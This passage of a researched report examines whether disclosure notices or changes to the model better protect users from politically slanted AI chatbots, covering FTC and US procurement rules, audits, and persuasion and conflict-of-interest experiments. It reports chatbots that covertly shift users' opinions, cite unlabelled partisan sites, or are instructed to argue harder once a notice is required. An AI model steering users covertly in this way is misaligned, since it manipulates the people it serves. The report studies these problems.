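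Three digital rights groups (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026) quote a clause that lets vendors meet the order's requirement for transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's system prompt. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a user's first message, like the hidden instructions in the persuasion experiments.

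The purchasing rules followed in December 2025, when the White House budget director issued the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report outputs that violate the two principles. Depending on how they plan to use a model, they may also ask about its training and system prompts, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Under the memo, agencies are to avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. The memo does not ban any particular model, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

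These documents go to the agency. An official who reads a system prompt before signing a contract may reject a slanted model, which would protect every employee who would have used it. But if the agency buys the model anyway, an employee who asks it to summarize a policy debate may not see the documents. The experiments tested notices to users, so they provide no evidence about whether informing purchasers works.

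### The FTC's draft policy

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) proposed a policy under which companies may violate Section 5, the law it enforces against deceptive business practices, if they distort a model's output to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives". The FTC reasons that companies market their models as giving the best answers they can, so secretly training a model to favor something else misleads customers. The policy covers deliberate design choices, not ordinary errors.

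The draft lets companies comply through disclosure. A company may avoid deceiving customers by making "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model" (reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that the company later moves to the fine print probably wouldn't be either. The further a model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

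At the end of August, a month after the comment period closed, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date, and there is no sign of a final version since. Even a final version would create no new legal duties. It would only tell companies how the FTC intends to apply existing law.

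A prominent notice that stays on screen resembles the card and banner in the British experiment, but its content could be quite different. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, finds little guidance on what a company should write. The FTC's example, a statement that a system is designed to "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect", doesn't specify the objectives or which side they favor. DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected message was similarly vague and left ChatGPT's influence almost unchanged.

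The FTC also indicates that boilerplate won't be enough, so it may expect companies to name the objective. A more specific notice might protect users better, but it might also make some of them reject correct answers, as the partisan messages about ChatGPT did.

The FTC's standard is whether a notice changes the impression that a consumer would otherwise take away, which doesn't measure protection either. The warnings about flattery that Ibrahim and colleagues tested changed people's impression of a chatbot without reliably reducing its influence, so a similar notice might satisfy the FTC without protecting anyone.

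Critics also question whether consumers expect undistorted answers. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the FTC assumes companies have implicitly promised such answers, although its own standards call for evidence that consumers think so. The three digital rights groups likewise note that the draft cites no survey. If many users already expect some slant, a notice confirming it may add as little as the AI label did.

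### What chatbots tell users now

Chatbot users mostly see general reminders that a model can make mistakes, while companies' advertising encourages trust. The FTC's examples include xAI calling its chatbot Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic calling Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

Chatbots also reveal little about the politics of their sources. In September 2026, Politico published an audit of seven chatbots by analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The analysts asked election questions involving 12 partisan sites made to look like local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer identified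 a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), the text named no source except a partisan site.

Two websites, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, covered Alaska's Senate race. The Juneau Independent, an actual local newspaper, traced the first to American Independent Media and the second to One Nation, a group aligned with Republicans. A reader who saw either site's name in a chatbot's answer would have had no reason to suspect that a political organization was behind it.

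ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, that is 17 and 7 answers out of 24, and many of the differences among the other five are only one or two answers. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap could reflect a slant in the chatbots, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period.

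Because the questions involved these particular sites, the 48.2% probably overstates how often chatbots cite such sites in ordinary conversations about elections. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The audit did not measure whether the answers themselves were one-sided or whether they changed anyone's opinion. Still, the missing information is much like what the EU requires political advertisers to reveal about who is behind a message.

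### Slant that comes from instructions and slant that comes from training

When a chatbot has instructions to persuade, a notice can quote them, as the British card did. But a model can also acquire a slant in training, and then there may be no instruction to quote.

The three digital rights groups describe how this happens. A model first learns statistical patterns from a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions usefully, partly by having people judge which of several answers is best. Those judgments reflect the raters' values. The groups cite research by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who argue that even raters who represent the whole population would probably pass on the prevailing assumptions of their society. A slant can therefore emerge without anyone deciding on it, and developers have no neutral original version of the model to go back to.

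Publishing a system prompt would not reveal such a slant and might hide it. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested shifted the positions people took in their posts despite instructions to preserve the posts' meaning, so a user who read those instructions would have found nothing wrong.

The FTC's draft would cover a company that deliberately trained a model to favor a position, even if no prompt mentioned that position. It would not cover a company whose model acquired the same slant by accident, though users of both models would see the same one-sided answers. PPC Land also notes that the FTC draws no precise line between routine safety training and prohibited ideological steering.

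An honest notice about an acquired slant could only describe a tendency, such as "this model's answers on taxation tend to favor the left". It could not claim that the model has instructions to change the user's mind. In the closest existing test, by DiGiuseppe and Robison, messages about partisan training data cut ChatGPT's influence by 23% and 28%. But the two researchers told every participant that the data favored the *other* party. A truthful notice would have to tell everyone that the model favors the same side, and for many users that side would be their own.

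Nobody has tested how those users would react to the notice. If they made up half of all users, were as easily influenced as the rest, and were unaffected by the notice, the average protection rate would fall to about 12–14%. If they trusted the model more because it seemed to be on their side, the rate would be even lower.

US courts may also treat the two kinds of notice differently. The digital rights groups argue that forcing a company to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy would compel it to profess a belief, which the First Amendment forbids. They think courts might accept a duty to publish a system prompt, because the text already exists and its wording isn't in dispute. They also cite a legal analysis under which required assessments of possible bias are harder to defend. If that is right, the government could more easily require companies to disclose a slant that comes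 from instructions than one that comes from training.

### Who measures the slant

Before a company can disclose an acquired slant, someone has to measure it, and companies and auditors may disagree. For *Introducing NewsBench*, the research company Forum AI had experts judge 12,542 answers from four chatbots. It estimates that an answer about the US midterm elections had a 90% chance of a material flaw, such as a mistake of fact, obvious partisanship or reliance on foreign state media. Because the figure combines these flaws, it doesn't show how often the answers leaned to one side. In response, Anthropic asked to review the data and said that Claude is trained to be politically even-handed, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

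Standard tests of language models don't yet settle such disputes. The digital rights groups would welcome disclosure of test results in principle but think it is too early to require it. They cite a review of published tests that found weaknesses in nearly all of them, including missing or contested definitions of what they were meant to measure.

A correct measurement can also go out of date. In an MIT study of 16 million model responses about the 2024 US election, reported by Fortune (2025), the traits that models associated with each candidate changed during the campaign. For example, after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, models associated Donald Trump more with the words "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers could not tell whether events caused these changes, but a notice about a model's slant written in the spring might have been wrong by the fall.

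In the experiments, most researchers chose the model's position themselves, and most conversations covered a single question. A commercial chatbot answers questions on thousands of topics and may lean in different directions on different ones. Its maker could write a notice for each topic, which would require a great deal of measurement, or one general notice. The general notice would be far easier to write, but it would resemble the vague messages that had little effect.

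### Notices that people stop reading

People who see the same notice every day may stop paying attention to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect of their disclosure might weaken with repetition. None of the experiments on slanted or persuasive models has tested a warning over weeks of use.

Their results allow a rough estimate of how much inattention would weaken a notice's protection. The experiment kept its notice open for ten seconds, which few commercial products would do, and nearly four in five users took it in. If only one in five did, and the notice reduced the shift by the estimated 8.57 points for those users and did nothing for the others, the average reduction would be about 1.7 points. The protection rate would then be about 13% instead of 50%.

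Keeping the notice on screen, as the FTC's draft suggests for models that depart far from users' expectations, gives people more chances to see it but also gets them used to ignoring it. Article 50 could make this worse, because if every chatbot in Europe displays a label that tells users only what they already know, they may learn to skip whatever appears in that spot. The British intent disclosure appeared on the same card as the AI label, so users might also skip a real intent disclosure placed there.

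### Disclosures that may be false

In the experiments, the researchers wrote both the chatbot's instructions and the notice, so they knew whether the two matched. Outside an experiment, the company or campaign that runs the chatbot writes both, and it may gain from misstating the chatbot's purpose.

When the campaign in the British experiment was honest about its chatbot, the chatbot lost half of its influence and the campaign lost some goodwill. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the same could happen to governments and other institutions that use chatbots to inform the public. A campaign that falsely describes its chatbot as impartial avoids these losses unless someone catches it. If disclosures became common, users might also assume that a chatbot without one is neutral, much as some people in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues seem to have taken a missing AI label as a sign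 that a claim was true.

US purchasing rules fall short of the binding, audited disclosures that the two researchers recommend. Hickok (2026) criticizes the rules for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for requiring little scrutiny of existing contracts. The FTC can already act against companies that make false claims about their products, and its draft accepts only truthful disclosures. But the law it enforces concerns business practices, so it may not cover a political campaign that lies about its chatbot.

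An auditor with access to a chatbot's system prompt can compare it with the published version in minutes. That comparison would miss a slant that an operator had trained into the model, perhaps to keep it out of the prompt. To find that slant, the auditor would have to test the model's answers on many topics, and would again need an agreed way to measure it.

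## Disclosure compared with changing the model's behavior

A notice leaves the slant in place and relies on users to correct for it. Developers can instead train or instruct a model to favor neither side, which would also protect people who never read notices. Researchers have tested notices on thousands of people, but most work on correcting a model's slant has examined only the model's output, not its effect on users, so the two approaches are hard to compare directly.

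### The case for changing the model

The argument for changing the model has four premises:

1. Slanted models shift their users' opinions.
2. Many users do not notice the slant.
3. Warnings leave much of the shift in place.
4. A change to the model reaches every user.

Experiments with writing assistants and chatbots consistently show that slanted models can shift opinions, but researchers deliberately slanted most of those models and measured opinions minutes later. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot insert arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks, opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, and an accidental slant may have even less effect. Correcting a slant also won't remove all influence, since a neutral chatbot can shift opinions too. Still, a shift too small to matter to one person could affect a close election if it moved many voters the same way.

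How often people miss a slant is less clear. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, nearly half of the people who used a partisan chatbot did not report any bias, but people may notice a slant more easily in commercial models. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. But someone who thinks chatbots lean left may still not see which arguments are missing from an answer about zoning. Nobody has shown that noticing a slant makes people resist it. Failing to notice one matters mainly because it leaves people with no reason to check an answer or try another model.

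The intent disclosure in the British experiment left half of the shift in place. Cain, who studied conflicts of interest, describes an older experiment with a more discouraging result in a dissertation. In that experiment, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some of them read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make their answers artificially high, or artificially low. Answers moved strongly toward the suggestions, and the disclosures made no detectable difference. But only about 14 students saw each combination of the four kinds of disclosure and two kinds of suggestion, so the experiment could have missed a sizable benefit.

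The best objection to this premise is that notices can improve. Tags under individual replies removed 78% of a manipulative chatbot's influence. However, the tags relied on the chatbot's own record of its tactics, which a model slanted by accident doesn't have.

A developer's correction reaches every user only if nobody overrides it. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company's standards of even-handedness apply on its own platforms, but businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy. A correction can also be wrong. If a developer misjudges which way its model leans and corrects it in the wrong direction, it strengthens the slant for every user, whereas a mistaken warning affects only those who read it.

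### The case for disclosure

One argument for disclosure is that people disagree about how a corrected model should behave. Anthropic acknowledges that people don't agree on what counts as political bias or how to test for it. Suppose two-thirds of a city's residents oppose a congestion charge while most transport economists support it. A model could give each side equal space, follow public opinion and mostly present objections, or follow the experts and mostly present benefits. Each approach has reasonable defenders, and a developer who picks one makes a political choice for every user, whereas a notice at least lets users decide how much to adjust for the slant.

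This objection also applies to many notices. Anyone who warns that a model leans left has to choose a neutral point to measure from. Only a notice about the model's instructions avoids the problem, because whether those instructions exist is a matter of fact. Developers can also improve a model without agreeing on an exact neutral point. Anthropic gives the example of a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the opposing one. People with very different ideas of balance could agree that this model needs correcting.

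Some users may prefer a model with a declared outlook. A religious charity might want an assistant that reflects its teachings, and a trade union might want one that takes its members' side. An openly partisan assistant does not deceive these users, and making every model neutral would take away something they value. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that let people adjust ChatGPT's tone and give it standing instructions. OpenAI says these settings change how the model communicates facts but not the facts themselves, so they offer much less than a choice of political outlook.

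A like-minded model can still change the opinions of people who choose it, however. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, people whose chatbot shared their party's politics moved significantly more money toward the party's priorities than people with the neutral chatbot did. A model's declared outlook may therefore be accurate and welcome and still make users more partisan.

A malicious operator won't correct a model it slanted on purpose, as supporters of disclosure also point out, but it won't write an honest notice either unless the law requires one and someone enforces it. This is a reason for protections that don't depend on the operator's cooperation, such as independent audits, general warnings and education.

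### Whether education is more robust

Fisher and colleagues argue that teaching people about AI may be a more robust remedy than relying only on changes to models, because anyone can bias a model with a prompt.

Their own experiment shows how easy it is to bias a model. They gave each version of their chatbot the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. The neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions. The conservative and liberal versions, which had hidden instructions to answer as partisans, declined 6% and 0%. They used GPT-3.5, but researchers in 2026 got much newer models to argue for one side in the same way.

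The experiment provides little evidence that education would help. Its one significant result on AI knowledge doesn't show that knowledgeable users resisted the chatbot. People who detected a bias weren't measurably less influenced, though the analysis could have missed a protective effect.

Other researchers got better evidence by randomly assigning people to receive instruction. The lesson Fan and colleagues tested cut the chatbots' success rate by about a fifth, and Orchinik and Rand's general warnings probably reduced persuasion by a quarter to a half. In both cases, people used the chatbot shortly afterward, so the results don't show whether a school course would still help a year later.

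Education has the advantage that people keep it when they switch models, including to models whose operators want to mislead them. In that sense it is more robust than a correction that a prompt can undo, but its effect could still be weak. Because prompting is easy, it also helps developers who want to reduce a slant. Anthropic reports that its system prompt, which now includes instructions to be even-handed, can make a substantial difference to Claude's answers.

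### How much of the shift each remedy leaves

A simple calculation shows why reach matters so much. Some users heed a warning and others ignore it, so across all users:

average remaining shift = original shift × (1 − share who heed the warning × protection rate)

The protection rate here measures how much a warning reduces the model's influence on people who heed it. Suppose a slanted model shifts opinions by 12 points, and a warning halves the shift for the 30% of people who heed it. The average remaining shift is 12 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or 10.2 points, so the warning removes only 15% of the model's total influence.

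If the developer instead halves the model's slant and influence falls in proportion, 6 points of influence remain. The table compares this with other possibilities.

| Remedy | Average remaining shift |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Warning with 50% protection, heeded by 30% | 10.2 |
| Warning with 50% protection, heeded by everyone | 6.0 |
| Tags with 78% protection, heeded by 70% | 5.4 |
| Slant halved for every user | 6.0 |
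| Slant halved for 30% of users | 10.2 |
| Slant halved for every user, plus the warning heeded by 30% | 5.1 |

A general warning can protect users as much as halving the model's slant only if everyone heeds it, while very good tags could protect them slightly more than halving the slant does. But changing the model loses its advantage if the change also reaches only 30% of users, for example because the rest use products whose operators haven't made it. Users' views shift least when the remedies are combined, provided that the warning works as well against a weaker slant as against the original one.

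The 50% figure slightly understates how much a warning helps people who take it in, because the British experiment's average included people who had not taken in the disclosure. For those who had, the researchers estimated a reduction of 8.57 points, which is 68% of the unwarned group's shift. At that rate, the warning heeded by 30% would leave 9.6 points instead of 10.2.

The assumption that influence falls in proportion to slant is much less certain, because no experiment has varied the strength of a model's slant in steps. On topics that liberals usually support, Fisher and colleagues found that the liberal chatbot moved people no further than the neutral one, so halving its slant would probably not have reduced its influence. A milder slant might also seem more reasonable and lose little of its influence. However, the hidden arguments that Velez and colleagues tested were about a quarter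 as long as those in their open conversation and had only a tenth of the effect, though the two differed in other ways.

The 30% warning removes 1.8 points, or 15% of the shift. Halving the slant for every user is better as long as it removes more than that, even if it doesn't cut the shift exactly in half.

### Changing the words a writing assistant offers

Changing what a writing assistant suggests can change its users' judgments. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 Americans compare two applicants for a financial analyst job, "Jennifer" and "John", whose résumés were matched on grades, degree and other qualifications. Participants then wrote about 150 words on each applicant from memory, using an autocomplete tool that they had to consult at least eight times but could otherwise ignore.

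The tool always suggested neutral phrases for John. For Jennifer, it suggested neutral phrases to some participants, stereotypically feminine ones such as "warm and friendly" to others, and phrases about competence and confidence to a third group. Participants later proposed a salary for each applicant.

| Suggestions for Jennifer | Average salary for John | Average salary for Jennifer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
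| Neutral | $65,116 | $64,132 | $984 |
| Stereotypically feminine | $64,845 | $64,174 | $671 |
| Competence and confidence | $64,802 | $64,446 | $356 |

Only the last gap, $356, was not statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the competence suggestions eliminated the pay gap. That is too strong, because the estimated gap shrank but did not disappear. By a rough calculation from their tests, the 95% confidence interval for the $628 reduction compared with neutral suggestions runs from an increase of about $250 to a reduction of about $1,500, so the suggestions may have narrowed the gap considerably or not at all.

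Other judgments improved less or got worse. About 45% of participants chose Jennifer for the job with the competence suggestions, compared with 41% with neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the competence group, 126 people said they would enjoy working with Jennifer more than with John, compared with 149 in the neutral group. The researchers see this drop as a possible backlash against a woman who seems competent but not warm.

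The helpful suggestions were one-sided by design, and most participants seemed unaware of their purpose. So even if the pay gap did close, the experiment would not show that a corrected assistant influences its users less. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of influence that worries critics of slanted assistants to push people away from a bias they already had. The neutral suggestions left the largest pay gap, so a developer who wants fair decisions and one who wants to leave users' judgments alone might build different assistants. Users could reasonably want to know which one they have.

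### Light editing and deeper reframing

Removing loaded words may not be enough to make slanted text seem fairer. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite ten opinion headlines and their short descriptions from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel. In their first experiment, the model only replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" on the Civil Rights Act with "criticism", and "license to discriminate" with "permission". Among 176 Republicans, the rewriting had no significant effect on how biased or trustworthy they found the headlines, or on whether they would consider the article's point of view.

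In the second experiment, the model could restructure sentences and change the framing. It used the phrase "viewed as permitting discrimination" to present the claim that the policy allowed discrimination as a view some people held. Conservatives rated these headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy on a 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.48). The interval in the first experiment was −0.07 to 0.17, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments. Liberals also trusted the new versions slightly more.

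The model had instructions to match "a conservative communication style", so it adapted the text to one audience rather than aiming for neutrality. Reframing was also more likely than simple word swaps to change the substance. When other conservatives compared the headlines side by side, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time for reframing and 24% for word swaps.

Feroz and Kunst measured how receptive people were, not whether their opinions moved. Across both parties, reframing the headline raised people's willingness to consider the article's perspective by 0.19 points. The article's position had not changed, so the new headline might make a liberal argument more persuasive to conservatives. A developer who removes the obvious signs of a model's slant but leaves its position unchanged could increase the model's influence in the same way. Harrison also reports that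 people trust models more when they answer more neutrally, but this is therefore not evidence that those models influence people less.

The researchers also had language models simulate each participant. All six models predicted that the word swaps would make the headlines seem less biased and more trustworthy, but human readers showed no such effect. A company that relied on a model to check its corrections could misjudge people's reactions in the same way.

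### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

AI companies do use models to check for political bias. The method in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 then grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
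- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All the models did worse on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. The grader was also one of the tested models, so it could have favored answers like its own, and OpenAI left out answers that rely on web search.

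The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 concerned a political dispute, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 10% of those answers were biased.

Anthropic instead tests whether a model helps both sides equally. It gives the model 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the depth, engagement and evidence in the two responses. Its grades matched GPT-5's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

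| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so the ranking partly reflects these settings. All these models are now more than a year old.

A model could score perfectly on this test and still influence users a lot. A model that writes an equally forceful one-sided essay for anyone who asks counts as even-handed, but each user sees only one of the essays. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. The test also covers only single responses, while the persuasion experiments used conversations of several rounds.

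Neither company measured whether its changes reduced the model's influence on users. Nobody has shown how a grader's score relates to changes in people's opinions, so we can't put OpenAI's 30% into the calculation above and conclude that a 12-point shift would fall to 8.4. A company could measure the change in influence by randomly assigning people to the old or the new model and asking for their opinions before and after a conversation.

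The closest evidence comes from experiments that compared slanted models with neutral ones. In *The AI's Poker Face*, the study of spoken conversations, one slanted AI shifted opinions 0.91 points more than the control group's drift, and a non-directive AI shifted them 0.32 points more. Removing the slant therefore removed about 65% of the influence. This is good evidence that replacing a deliberately slanted model with a neutral one can protect people, but it doesn't show how much protection they gain when a company slightly reduces an accidental slant in a commercial model.

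### When disclosure makes advice more biased

In all of these comparisons the slant stays the same after a notice appears, but research on human advisers suggests that it might change. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that advisers gave more biased advice when the people they advised knew about their conflict of interest.

In the experiment Cain reports, some of the 147 students acted as estimators, who guessed the value of coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others acted as advisers, who examined the jar closely and suggested a value. The jars held $18.16 on average. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high.

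| What advisers earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more after a disclosure, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Compared with the first group, biased advice raised estimates by $2.60 without disclosure and $3.93 with it, a protection rate of about −51%. The difference between the two conflict groups' estimates could be chance, but the average error was significantly larger with disclosure ($6.69) than without it ($5.14). The average estimate after disclosure was close to the true value only because the biased advice offset people's tendency to guess too low. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), estimators judged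 house prices and had better information, but they again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

The researchers propose two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports stronger evidence for reduced guilt. People judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came before it, while expecting their advice to be discounted led some advisers to exaggerate more and others to hold back.

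Something similar can happen with a chatbot even if it feels no guilt, because the people who run it can respond to a disclosure rule. A campaign that has to post a notice could instruct its chatbot to argue harder, or keep adjusting it until warned users change their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr prevented any such response by hiding from the model which notice each person had seen. Their 50% protection rate therefore measures only how users react to the notice.

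A fairly small increase in slant could cancel a warning's benefit. If influence rises in proportion to slant, an 18% stronger slant would cancel a warning that halves the shift for the 30% of users who heed it. If the warning halved the shift for everyone, the slant would have to double. In the coin experiment, advisers' exaggeration beyond their private estimates more than doubled after disclosure, from $3.32 to $7.10.

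Unlike anonymous students, developers have reputations to protect and customers who may leave. Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when people receive feedback on the advice or can punish bad advisers. But Cain and Banker argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious who was lying. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe that its drug is best, and a patient can rarely prove otherwise. Developers who share their model's assumptions may likewise think its answers are balanced, and a one-sided answer made up of true statements is hard to punish.

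Disclosure has worked better when advisers could avoid a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped people estimate the number of filled dots in a large grid. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, they overstated the number by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it. When they could choose how they earned money, 63% accepted the conflict if it would stay secret, but only 33% did if they had to disclose it. Advisers who had this choice overstated the number by an average of 8 dots with disclosure and 62 without it.

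A slant that comes from instructions is a conflict of interest that a developer can avoid by not writing them. A duty to disclose such instructions might lead some companies to drop them, which would protect even users who never read a notice. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when health and safety disclosures have helped, the benefit has more often come from changes by the organizations that had to disclose than from changes by the people who received the information. An accidental slant is harder to avoid, so the same pressure might achieve less. A political campaign that runs a chatbot to persuade voters also has little reason to give up its slant. In the dot experiment, a third of the advisers kept their conflict of interest even though they had to reveal it.
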